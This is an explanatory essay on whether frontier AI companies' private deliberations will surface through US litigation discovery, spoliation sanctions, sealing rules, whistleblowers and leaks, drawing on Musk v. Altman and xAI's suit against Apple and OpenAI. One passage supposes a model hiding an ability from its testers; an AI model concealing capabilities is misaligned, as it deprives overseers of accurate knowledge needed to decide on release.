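# Whether AI labs' internal reasoning will remain discoverable in future

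## How a company's private deliberations become public evidence

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models. Each of them regularly has to decide whether to train a new model, what to test before release, when to release it and to whom. The company normally gives public reasons for such a decision, in a blog post or a safety document. Its staff also argue about the decision among themselves, in chat threads, emails, memos and meetings, and what they write or say to one another there is the company's internal reasoning. (The phrase can also mean the step-by-step text that some AI models generate before they answer, which is a different subject.)

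AI companies' public reasons for their decisions may well match their private ones, but a court, regulator or historian can check only if the private record survives and leaves the company. In the United States, where these companies have their headquarters and face most of their lawsuits, outsiders obtain such records mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

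Two weeks before a launch, a research manager might write to a product executive, "Cyber evals won't be done by the 14th, but if we slip, they ship first." Four things must happen before an outsider can read that message years later, and different rules govern each one. The manager must type it instead of saying it in person, a copy must survive, someone with the legal power to demand it must make a request that covers it, and the copy that person receives must then become public.

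### Writing it and keeping it

Litigation rules do not require a company to write down why it released a model. If a manager explains the reason to a colleague only in conversation, the only record is what the two of them remember. A lawyer can question them under oath, but they may have forgotten details or may hedge their answers.

How long the message lasts depends first on the company's retention policy, which sets when each kind of record is deleted. A company might keep email for years and chat for a month. Some staff may use ephemeral messaging apps such as Signal, which can erase each message automatically after a set time. Deleting on a schedule is ordinarily lawful, and companies have routine reasons for it, such as storage costs and data protection.

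Under settled law, a company must preserve information once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. David Campbell (2014) states this rule in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the report he wrote as chair of the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Civil Rules. The committee rejected proposals to start the duty only when a plaintiff files suit, because too much evidence would be lost before then. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, explains that the company owes this duty to the court, not to its opponent. A company normally meets it by sending the relevant staff a litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting information, and by switching off automatic deletion on their accounts.

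The two sides often disagree by a year or more about when a company began to "reasonably anticipate" a case. X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI on August 25, 2025, over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. In a brief accusing xAI of destroying evidence, OpenAI (2026) argues that the duty to preserve evidence began on or soon after June 10, 2024, when Apple and OpenAI announced the deal and Elon Musk publicly attacked it. If that is right, the duty covered fourteen months of messages sent before the lawsuit was filed.

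The duty to preserve records is also limited to material relevant to the expected lawsuit. A company that expects a copyright suit has to keep messages about training data, but it may lawfully delete the manager's remark about unfinished cyber tests on its usual schedule, even if historians would have wanted it.

Large companies have tended to err on the side of preserving documents. In a letter to the same advisory committee, Microsoft (2011) reported 14,805 separate holds on individual employees across 329 legal matters, an average of 45 custodians (people whose files a party preserves or searches) per matter. Only about a third of the holds concerned active litigation.

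### When the message is gone: Rule 37(e)

Suppose a chat app erased a message that the company had a duty to preserve. Destroying evidence, or failing to keep it, in breach of that duty is called spoliation. In federal court, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the spoliation of electronic information. The current version of the rule took effect on December 1, 2015, and a judge must make three findings before taking any action under it.

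1. The company should have preserved the message. The rule creates no duty of its own; as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) puts it, the older judge-made duty stays in place. If the duty had not yet begun, or did not extend to this message, the inquiry ends.
2. The company lost the message because it failed to take reasonable steps. The standard is reasonableness and not perfection, and the judge may consider the company's resources and sophistication. A frontier developer with its own engineers and a large legal department can expect little indulgence.
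3. Further discovery cannot restore or replace the message. The executive's copy, a backup or a forwarded email would do, and then no sanction follows under this rule.

The judge's options then depend on harm and motive. If the loss prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can include letting both sides tell the jury about the deletion and letting the jury weigh it with the other evidence. The rule does not assign either side the burden of proving prejudice, because a party can hardly show the value of a message it never saw.

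A judge may impose the severe sanctions only after finding that the company acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". The judge may then draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that the message was unfavourable or telling the jury that it may or must presume so. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, either of which means that the guilty party loses. The judge need not separately find prejudice, because intent itself suggests that the evidence mattered. Even after finding intent, the judge is not obliged to impose these sanctions; Campbell advises that "the remedy should fit the wrong".

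The committee required intent partly because the federal appeals courts disagreed about what could justify an adverse inference. Before 2015, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), another Judicature article, the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and the D.C. Circuit in at least one circumstance, had accepted negligence as enough, while others demanded bad faith. A company with business nationwide had to plan for the strictest court it might face, and many told the committee that they were spending millions of dollars to store data for lawsuits that might never come. Microsoft, one of the companies that complained, wanted a limit of ten key custodians per case, a two-year limit on how far back the duty to preserve reached, and sanctions only for wilful destruction that also caused prejudice. The committee granted much less. It decided that no detailed preservation code could fit the variety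 of federal cases, and it rewrote only the consequences of losing data.

A person who destroys a message to keep it from an opponent probably thought it damaging, so a jury can sensibly infer that it was. Losing a message through carelessness reveals nothing about its content, which might even have helped the person who lost it. Telling the jury to presume the worst could then tilt the trial more than the message itself would have. The Second Circuit had taken the opposing view in 2002, that whoever lost the evidence should bear the risk of what it contained. Campbell grants that this view has "some equitable appeal", but he answers that electronic losses will become more common, that the penalty is heavy, and that fear of it leads people to preserve too much. He adds that electronic information usually exists in several places, so a careless loss does less damage.

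That last premise was sound for email, which leaves copies in inboxes and on servers. It is much weaker for disappearing chats, which the app clears from every phone in the conversation. Intent is also hard to prove when a default setting deletes messages and no one makes a day-to-day decision to destroy anything. This was the case with Google employee chats, which were deleted after 24 hours under a practice dating from 2008, according to *Antitrust Sanctions* by the law firm BakerHostetler.

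The 2015 change did not alter the law on paper and other tangible evidence. Some circuits, including the Ninth, which covers California, accept negligence as grounds for an adverse inference when such evidence is lost. A company there may face that inference for carelessly losing the only printed copy of a memo, but not for carelessly losing the same memo stored as a file.

### Getting it out of the company

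If a copy survives, the opponent must still be entitled to it. The 2015 text of Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense" if it is also proportional to the needs of the case. The judiciary issued that text with explanatory notes as *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the same title as Campbell's report. The rule has changed since, most recently on December 1, 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025), so the 2015 text is no longer complete.

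Discovery is limited to material relevant to the claims and defenses in the lawsuit. Until the 2015 amendment, a judge could, for good cause, allow discovery of anything relevant to the broader subject of the case. What an AI company must disclose therefore depends heavily on who sues it and for what. A rival with a competition claim can ask about pricing and market share. The manager's message would be more relevant in a suit by someone the model had harmed, or by investors the company had told that testing was complete.

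Proportionality depends on six factors: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. An AI company can object that the volume of its chat logs makes a request too burdensome, but its opponent can find some replies in the committee's notes. When one party holds nearly all the information, that party bears the heavier burden, "and properly so". The money at stake is only one factor, and a case about public policy may matter far beyond the sum in dispute. A boilerplate objection that a request is disproportionate is not enough.

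The lawyers then negotiate which employees, called custodians, will have their accounts searched, over which dates and with which search terms. Microsoft put 45 people under legal hold in its average case but collected files from only 12. If neither the research manager nor the executive is a custodian, the message won't be collected, and the company will have broken no rule. Search terms can miss it too, since a search for "safety" would not find "Cyber evals won't be done by the 14th".

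Privilege also lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice, and a related protection covers material prepared for trial. If the manager had written to the company's lawyer to ask whether an early launch would breach a contract, the company could withhold that message. Copying a lawyer into a commercial argument does not make the argument privileged. Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts, so the opponent can still ask the manager under oath whether the tests were finished. Disputes could easily arise because a thread about a release may mix legal advice with engineering and business judgement, and the company's own lawyers decide first what to withhold. Their mistakes can be partly undone, since a party that hands over a privileged document by accident can claim it back. A judge can also write the parties' agreement on such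 errors into an order.

### From the opponent's lawyers to the public

Producing a message in discovery gives it to the other side but does not by itself make it public. Under Rule 26(c), a judge may, for good cause, issue a protective order to shield a party from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". In large commercial cases, the two sides commonly agree on such an order early, and each then labels its own documents by level of confidentiality. The strictest labels exclude even the opposing company's staff. xAI marked its first answers about ephemeral messaging "outside counsel's eyes only", which limited them to OpenAI's outside law firms, so OpenAI described the answers in its public brief without reproducing them.

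Most documents handed over in discovery go no further. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Sarah Vance, 2025) records that since 2000 the federal rules have kept discovery requests and responses out of the court file until a party uses them in the proceeding. The manager's message can become public once a lawyer attaches it to a motion or shows it to a witness at trial.

At that point a company that wants secrecy has to ask the court to seal all or part of a filing, which closes it to the public, and the test is harder to meet. Every federal circuit recognises a strong presumption of public access to court records, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes in *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure Governing the Sealing of Judicial Records*. A protective order does not by itself justify sealing. In *Proposed Amendment to FRCP 5 (Filings Under Seal)*, the American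 Association for Justice and Public Justice, speaking for plaintiffs' lawyers and open-court advocates, asked the advisory committee to write that distinction into the rules. The committee dropped the idea in October 2025 because, according to Vance, courts already understand the difference and much case law reflects it.

The committee's answer concerned whether judges know the standard, not whether they apply it. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom and her co-authors drew on more than two million civil dockets and coded over 600 sealing orders by hand. They report that trial courts apply a laxer standard than the one their own circuits announce. Her group is campaigning for a new rule, so there is reason to check the coding closely when the full study appears.

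### A hundred messages

In a hypothetical case, a company's staff write 100 messages about a model release. Of these, 40 survive, the company produces 10 in a lawsuit, and 1 ends up in a public court file. The average rates at these three stages are 40, 25 and 10 percent, which multiply to 1 percent. That figure is an average, so a particular message's chance of becoming public may be higher or lower.

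That holds only if every message has the same odds. If 10 of the 100 are candid about the real reasons for the release and the other 90 are routine scheduling, the same totals can arise in very different ways.

| Invented scenario | 10 candid messages: kept, produced, public | 90 routine messages: kept, produced, public |
|---|---|---|
| Content makes no difference at any stage (averages) | 4, 1, 0.1 | 36, 9, 0.9 |
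| Staff delete the candid messages first | 0, 0, 0 | 40, 10, 1 |
| Deletion ignores content, but lawyers hunt for candour | 4, 4, 1 | 36, 6, 0 |

Each row adds up to 40 messages kept, 10 produced and 1 made public, but the chance that a candid message becomes public is 1 percent in the first row, zero in the second and 10 percent in the third. That chance is the product of three rates for candid messages alone: the share that survives, the share of those that the company produces, and the share of those that somebody files openly. Outsiders rarely know the first rate, because deleted messages leave little to count. Good lawyers raise the other two by looking for candid messages, but if none survive, none can become public.

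There is some evidence that companies can delete their most sensitive messages first. OpenAI's brief relies on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who states that xAI executives made messages disappear sooner when the information was more sensitive. This is an opponent's allegation from a witness who now works at OpenAI, and it covers one company over the roughly four months he spent there. If it is accurate, the average survival rate for xAI's messages would be a very poor guide to how many of the sensitive ones survive.

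Copies can also make a message more likely to survive than the average retention rate suggests. If five people receive a message and each independently has a 40 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. But if a single timer clears all five phones at once, the message is no more likely to survive with five copies than with one.

Microsoft gave the committee page counts for its average case in 2011. It preserved 48,431,250 pages, collected 12,915,000, had lawyers review 645,750, and produced 141,450. About 142 served as evidence, or roughly one in 340,000 of the pages preserved. However, Microsoft was lobbying for narrower duties, and it estimated the last figure from a Northwestern University survey, which found that parties use about 1 in 1,000 produced pages. Much of the reduction also came from removing duplicates and irrelevant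 files. The count starts with the pages Microsoft preserved, so it excludes anything that was already gone.

### Ways around a lawsuit

Government agencies can also obtain a company's messages without a private lawsuit. Their investigative subpoenas compel a company to hand over documents while officials are still deciding whether they have a case. In 2024 the antitrust division of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission rewrote their standard subpoenas and preservation letters to name ephemeral messages explicitly. They warned that failure to produce these messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges, BakerHostetler reports. Individuals have more reason to fear a criminal charge than a jury instruction against their employer. Investigators generally keep the files they obtain confidential, so the public may see nothing unless the agency sues or publishes its findings.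 If it sues, the dispute over sealing them begins as in any other case.

A whistleblower report starts with an employee who has seen an internal message and thinks someone in authority should know about it. The report may go to a regulator, a state attorney general or a channel inside the company, and California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who make one. Few people see the report at first, and they may have to keep the details confidential to protect the source. But the employee can point to a document that no outsider would have known to request, and a photograph of a disappearing message remains after the message is deleted.

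A leaked document reaches a journalist first and then the public, perhaps within days, without a judge ruling on relevance or privilege. The leaker chooses what to hand over and the newsroom chooses what to print, so readers may see a manager's message without an executive's reply. The company may also dispute the message's meaning or authenticity.

Anyone can buy a memoir, though it usually appears years after the events it describes. Memoirists write from memory, with reputations to defend and sometimes under confidentiality agreements, and nobody cross-examines them before publication. But they can report remarks made in the corridor, which no retention policy covered and no subpoena for documents could have reached.

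## Three forecasts about the record AI companies will leave

In May 2026, after a two-week trial, a California jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The trial made public years of private emails, texts, Slack messages and diary entries. Executives at other AI companies could react by putting less in writing, leaving less for the next trial to reveal. They could carry on much as before, because a large company has to write things down and some of what it writes becomes public. Or they could keep writing things down but settle the next lawsuit early, so that only the lawyers and regulators who already hold the documents ever read them.

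### A thinner record

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came out of the trial with less embarrassment than the other main figures. Fast Company Middle East's *The OpenAI lawsuit became a master class* credits this partly to his reluctance to put his thoughts in writing, even in internal discussions about replacing and then reinstating Altman. The article's lesson is that a phone call is often safer than a text. Any executive can do the same without breaking the rules on evidence, which penalize a company for losing records but not for never making them.

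Lawyers gave companies similar advice long before the AI boom. FindLaw's *Spoliation of E-Mail Evidence* recommends an email policy and staff training because they may "reduce the creation of needlessly harmful e-mail evidence". In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta criticised Google for going much further to avoid a paper trail. A company can also shorten its deletion schedule before it expects a lawsuit and put lawyers in charge of sensitive discussions. Not all of those discussions would qualify for privilege, but an opponent who can't read them will struggle to prove that the company withheld them wrongly.

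A small change in behaviour would be enough for this forecast to come true. If executives still type 99 percent of what they typed before, but discuss by phone whether to overrule a safety objection, the record will lose most of its value even though it is nearly as large.

The case rests mainly on arguments about companies in general. Nell Minow, a corporate governance advocate whom Fast Company Middle East interviewed, tells executives to assume everything they write will become public. But she thinks people like Musk and Altman come from a "go fast, break things" culture that does not encourage restraint.

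### A record that stays rich

Musk himself supplied some evidence for Minow's view. In the middle of the dispute he threatened by text to make Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman "the most hated men in America" if OpenAI refused to settle. If a pending lawsuit did not stop him from typing that, a general warning about discovery probably won't stop others. (He may not have minded if people read it, of course.)

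Companies that tidy up their formal papers may gain little from it. Rubinowitz, a litigator who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, points out in *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications* (Los Angeles Daily Journal, 2026) that executives still separate official communications from informal ones, while courts increasingly do not. According to Rubinowitz, the evidence that shaped the OpenAI case came from late-night texts, Slack discussions and personal reflections, not polished board memoranda.

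A more general reason to expect a rich record is that people forget things and misunderstand each other, so they need to write things down. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, gives the example of a document on pricing policy that might prove anti-competitive conduct in court, but that managers need to carry out the policy. An AI company preparing a release is in the same position, because its engineers can't pass a table of test results to several hundred colleagues by telephone.

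Copies of documents spread, and the people who hold them have their own interests. Sanchirico recounts how the financier Ivan Boesky ordered the destruction of ledgers that reflected a secret agreement with Michael Milken. Boesky's secretary had already copied them without telling him, and the copies became a key part of the prosecution. Sanchirico also quotes a legal guide that tells lawyers to warn clients that their employees "will not be willing to go to prison for them".

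Each new lawsuit also widens a company's duty to preserve records. A company that expected only a copyright suit must keep much more of what its managers wrote about a release if an injured user and a group of shareholders sue it.

### A record that exists out of public sight

This forecast rests on how civil procedure ordinarily works rather than on predictions about AI companies. Most documents produced in discovery never reach the public court file, and government investigators usually keep the documents they collect confidential. Courts and agencies could therefore become much better at obtaining documents from AI companies without the public seeing many more of them.

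The Musk trial may push in this direction. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Fast Company Middle East that "discovery can be the real trial". A defendant who agrees with her has a strong reason to settle before the exhibits become public. Paying one plaintiff may also be easier than changing how thousands of employees write to each other.

But a company can settle only if the plaintiff accepts the money. Musk lost, but he might still count the disclosures as a partial victory because they embarrassed his rivals. Few plaintiffs are rich enough to prefer public disclosure to a settlement, so his case is weak evidence that the next one will also reach a public trial.

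### What the theory predicts when penalties rise

Sanchirico, a professor of law and business at the University of Pennsylvania, treats evidence as something businesses manage long before anyone sues. He defines tampering to include preventing the creation of documents as well as shredding them. The law mostly punishes destruction "downstream", when a lawsuit is pending or imminent. Earlier scholars had complained that this only moves the destruction "upstream", to a time when the rules barely apply. A company goes furthest upstream by never creating the document, which Sanchirico calls a "sure fire method" of keeping a plaintiff from seeing it.

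A related paper, *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, examines offenders who have several ways to avoid detection, only some of which the authorities can punish. Cracking down on the punishable ones does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall or deter the underlying offence. Under some conditions, it would be better to leave punishable avoidance alone or even subsidise it.

In an invented example, two memos about a model release would each do a company 10 units of expected harm in court. If the company uses a memo and then destroys it, it gets the memo's benefit but faces an expected penalty of 4 units. If it never writes the memo, it risks nothing in court but has to work without it.

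| Invented memo | Write and keep | Write, use, destroy | Never write | Cheapest at a penalty of 4 | Cheapest at a penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aside that a rival will ship first | 10 | 4, rising to 15 | 6 | Destroy | Never write |
| A summary of failed safety tests | 10 | 4, rising to 15 | 12 | Destroy | Keep |

The higher penalty leads the company to keep the memo it needs for its work and eliminate the one it doesn't. If real companies behave like this, tougher sanctions would leave a larger record with fewer remarks about motive. Counting the surviving documents would therefore not show that the reasons behind a release had become harder to find.

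Sanchirico worries less than earlier scholars about companies destroying evidence early, because years before a lawsuit, a company doesn't know who will sue it, over what, or which documents will matter. Courts add to the uncertainty by letting plaintiffs prove their cases with almost any relevant evidence. If only one document could prove a claim, the company could destroy it, but if any ten of twenty admissible documents were enough, a company that had all twenty would have to destroy eleven.

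This argument is weaker for chat than for paper. It depends on destruction taking effort, so that a company has to choose what to destroy. Sanchirico cites another law professor, John Beckstrom, who remarked in 1966 that it is easier to keep everything than to decide what to throw away. A deletion timer makes it just as easy to throw everything away. Uncertainty about future lawsuits also does little to protect the most candid remarks, because an executive can guess that "we launched before the tests were done" would look bad in almost any lawsuit.

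Another drawback of heavier penalties is that they send what Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls a "mixed message". They encourage people to do less to avoid detection, but also to hide more carefully whatever they still do. He prefers procedures that exploit people's poor memories and the fragility of their agreements to cover things up. Lawyers can, for instance, question five people separately about the same meeting. If the five have agreed on a story, each has to remember it and wonder whether the others will stick to it. This gives an opponent some way to investigate even a conversation that nobody wrote down, though the answers come years later and from witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

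Sanchirico also argues that trials are meant mainly to influence how people behave in future, and only secondarily to find out what happened. On this view, courts could succeed by making companies more careful with their products and still leave historians a poor account of why those companies acted as they did. Judges may therefore stop tightening the rules before the record is complete.

The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. When Sanchirico reviewed the research in 2004, he found that nearly all experts thought tampering was rampant and the law lax, but he found no systematic evidence for either belief. His model also assumes a rational person who ignores ethics. He chose that assumption to test the law against its worst users, but many employees keep awkward documents because they think they should.

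### The case for deleting early

Companies also delete messages for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* (2013), a chapter in the American Bar Association's book on spoliation, says that indefinite retention would be prohibitively expensive. *The rise of ephemeral messaging apps in the business world*, advice to companies from the law firm Faegre Drinker, adds that hackers cannot steal data a company no longer holds, and that smaller archives make discovery cheaper.

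The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), from a legal research institute, develops the argument in most detail. Old data is hard to clear out because someone has to review it after everyone has forgotten why it exists. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to limit how much personal data they keep and for how long, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. In 2019 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million in a case about years-old private data. The commentary notes that organisations launching a new product or handling sensitive intellectual property may rely on ephemeral messaging for security, and every frontier AI company fits that description. The commentary also says judges and regulators should not presume that a company uses ephemeral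 messaging to hide something.

These are good reasons to delete many messages, but most do not apply to an argument about whether to release a model. The commentary's examples of data without lasting value are routine communications, meeting requests and duplicate email chains. It advises companies to identify which records must stay out of disappearing chats. It also describes "quasi-ephemeral" apps, which can delete messages by default while preserving selected content. A company could therefore delete its scheduling messages and still keep the records of its release decisions. Storage costs are hardly a reason to delete those records, since the chats of a dozen executives take up almost no space.

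Security is harder to dismiss, because those same chats are the ones a competitor or a foreign spy would most like to read. It also makes motives hard to infer. xAI executives allegedly set shorter timers for more sensitive messages, which would make equal sense whether they wanted to keep secrets from thieves or from courts.

Some judges have found the second motive proven. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), a federal court in California ruled without a trial against defendants who had, among other things, adopted an ephemeral messaging app to conceal relevant communications. In finance, US law requires brokers and dealers to keep communications relating to their business for three years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's examiners advise the firms they oversee to prohibit apps that destroy messages automatically. Like AI labs, banks and brokers hold secrets that thieves want, so security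 does not by itself make retention unworkable.

### Will staff write down safety concerns?

Both sides of the retention debate appeal to candour. The Sedona Conference reports that users exchange information more easily when they expect their discussions to stay confidential. Minow worries that people who expect the opposite will be too cautious about writing things down. She argues that such caution undermines frank internal debate, erodes a company's memory, and removes the paper trail from which the company or law enforcement could later learn what went wrong.

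Kreps advises executives to write with more discipline and "document intent, options, rationale without the snark or speculation". Leaving out the snark is harmless, but leaving out speculation could do real damage in AI safety. Suppose a tester suspects, from only two odd transcripts, that a model is hiding an ability. Her warning would be speculative, but if she waits for stronger evidence, the company may release the model first. She would do better to write down the suspicion and say how weak the evidence is.

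Unlike her managers, the tester also has a reason to put her concerns in writing. If they overrule her and something goes wrong, an email proves that she warned them. The managers may prefer to answer her in person, which would leave a record of her warnings but very little about why they rejected them. That could hurt the managers too, since old documents sometimes show that suspicious-looking conduct was innocent.

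The Musk trial can't show whether fear of discovery stops people from writing things down, because it revealed only what they did write. Many of the messages were also years old. If the trial has made executives more careful, outsiders will find out only when messages sent after May 2026 come out in a later lawsuit.

### The facts that divide the forecasts

Each of the three forecasts may turn out partly right, because a company could easily end up with more documents but fewer candid ones, and with most of its documents under seal. How accurate each forecast proves depends on six factual questions.

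- **What lawsuits reach.** A dispute over a company's founding or a commercial deal can bring out very frank messages without touching any decision to test or release a model.
- **Whether sanctions deter deletion.** If courts stop finding destroyed messages, staff may be keeping them, or they may have stopped writing them. The two look identical from the outside.
- **What AI companies write and keep.** This includes which apps their executives use, how the timers are set, and whether anyone records the reasons for a release as well as the decision.
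- **Whom whistleblower laws protect.** The person who saw the important message may be a contractor, or may be worried about a danger that the law does not cover.
- **What settlements close off.** A great deal depends on whether the parties settle before or after their lawyers file the documents in court.
- **What governments can force out.** Documents that a regulator collects are at least preserved, even if the public never reads them.

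## What lawsuits have revealed about AI companies so far

Musk v. Altman has probably put more of an AI company's private correspondence before the public than any other lawsuit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, and ended on May 18. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable purpose when they added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft of helping them.

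Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the two sides put hundreds of pages of private messages and notes in evidence. Jurors also saw entries from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's side calls a diary. They heard from former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were involved in removing Altman as chief executive in 2023.

Historians have the exhibits, but the case produced no finding about why OpenAI's leaders acted as they did. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late, and the jury took about 90 minutes to agree that he had. The jurors therefore never reached the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

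Musk promised to appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and the judge had set aside his antitrust and other competition claims for a second phase. On May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, written in Chinese after August 10, reports that she had not yet ruled on the request and that he had not filed a notice of appeal.

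The second phase could reach newer documents than the first, since it concerns OpenAI's arrangements with Microsoft for money, computing power and technology, but the parties may settle it privately. MLex (2026) reported that on July 1 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate all claims that have not reached final judgment. The mediation is confidential, and Proctor has to tell the court only whether it took place and whether it resolved the dispute.

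### Mostly the founding years

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list kept during the trial, describes 83 exhibits that the court had released by May 1, the end of the trial's first week. Of these, 62 (75 percent) date from 2018 or earlier, and the median date is September 2017. More than twenty are tax returns, donation records, charity-fund papers and messages about an office lease.

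Only seven of the 83 exhibits date from after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They include two of Musk's social media posts, his texts with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a list of agreed facts prepared for the case. None of the seven deals with a decision to train, test or release a model. Two exhibits in the whole list concern a particular language model, GPT-3, which OpenAI licensed to Microsoft in 2020. One of those two is a public post by Musk.

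These figures somewhat overstate the share of old material in the full trial, because the first week's exhibits centred on Musk's dealings with his co-founders and later witnesses brought newer evidence. Big Technology's summary of the first two weeks, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, mentions texts from the 2023 board crisis and emails among Microsoft executives, but it also describes a trial largely about OpenAI's earlier days.

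The table below lists seven documents that bear on who controls an AI company or how it releases its technology. The third column gives an upper limit on the lag, because some of the trial exhibits had already appeared in pretrial filings and OpenAI had posted a number of founding-era emails on its website.

| Written | Public by | Longest lag | Medium | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | April 2026 | 10 years 6 months | Email | Altman proposes a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous |
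| September 2017 | April 2026 | 8 years 7 months | Email | A proposed ownership table gives Musk 51.2 percent of a for-profit OpenAI |
| November 2017 | January 2026 | 8 years 2 months | Private journal | Brockman wants a for-profit company and worries about being honest with Musk |
| February 2018 | April 2026 | 8 years 2 months | Text | Musk tells an associate to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI while Tesla recruits its staff |
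| October 2020 | April 2026 | 5 years 6 months | Text | Altman defends the GPT-3 licence: OpenAI needs billions to compete with DeepMind |
| November 2023 | May 2026 | 2 years 6 months | Text | Altman and Microsoft executives discuss who should join OpenAI's new board |
| February 2025 | May 2026 | 1 year 3 months | Text | Musk asks Zuckerberg about a joint bid for OpenAI's intellectual property |

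For the documents that took longest to become public, most of the delay came before anyone sued. When Musk first sued in February 2024, Brockman's journal entry was already more than six years old, and it became public 23 months later. The GPT-3 text was over three years old when he sued and came out within another 26 months. The board texts were only three months old but still took about 27 months to come out. If someone sued over a model the day after its release in October 2026, and the case moved at the same speed, the company's messages would become public around the end of 2028. A simpler case might move faster, since Musk changed his legal arguments many times.

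A few of the oldest emails do contain internal reasoning about releasing AI. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Two months later, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The recruitment argument for openness is much more practical than the public one about benefiting humanity.

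But the founders were discussing hypothetical machines. The closest evidence about a decision on a real, recent model is the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Big Technology, she claimed Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review by the company's deployment safety board. Her claim directly concerns how OpenAI decided whether a model was ready, but it took up only a small part of a trial about something else.

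### The legal claim decides which files open

Swift and Miller (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed at a hearing in March, before the trial, about whether witnesses should be allowed to testify that AI could wipe out humanity. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo later told the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, that "we all could die because of AI". She accepted that AI posed risks but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she said this because Musk's legal claims concerned a charitable trust.

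The judge was more willing to hear about Musk's attendance at the Burning Man festival in 2017. In a pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) held that it was relevant to how much attention he had paid to his negotiations with OpenAI, which supposedly took place in the same period. The court also found his relationship with Shivon Zilis, a close associate who later joined OpenAI's board, relevant to her credibility as a witness and her role as a go-between. However, the judge warned the lawyers that dwelling on such topics could unfairly prejudice the jury.

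These rulings are consistent, because the jury had to decide what the founders had promised one another and when Musk learned of a possible breach. A festival trip during the negotiations could bear on that, but the safety of a model released years later could not help the jury much. Musk had also narrowed the case himself. He began with more than 20 claims, and only two remained in the days before the trial, according to the newspaper Mint: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

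A judge in Texas made a similar distinction at an earlier stage, before documents leave the company. In X Corp. and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI, Musk's companies claim that Apple unlawfully shut out their chatbot, Grok, by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. They asked for OpenAI's source code, arguing they needed it to show whether Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once.

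OpenAI replied that it had already handed over technical descriptions of the relevant software interfaces. It also offered an agreement that neither side would use source code as evidence, or one that barred code-based arguments about technical infeasibility. In an *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused xAI's request. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray held that the claim of unlawful exclusion "sets the boundaries of relevant discovery" and that the code fell outside them. Even if the code had been relevant, he would have found the request disproportionate, because xAI had not first tried to get the information from less sensitive material. Ray acknowledged that the code "would be of great interest" to a competitor, but that interest did not entitle xAI to see it.

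xAI also wanted Jan Leike as a custodian. Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, before he left for Anthropic in 2024. Anyone studying how OpenAI weighed safety against speed would want to search his files early on. xAI argued that he had probably sent or received relevant documents, while OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition because he had worked on a separate project.

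Ray sided with OpenAI, finding Leike's documents relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*. Leike had not worked on the Apple integration, and the timing of his departure also counted against the request.

The ruling depended on the iPhone deal, so it doesn't show what Leike's files contain. It does suggest that OpenAI has little legal reason to preserve his messages about safety for this antitrust suit, though its other lawsuits may give it one.

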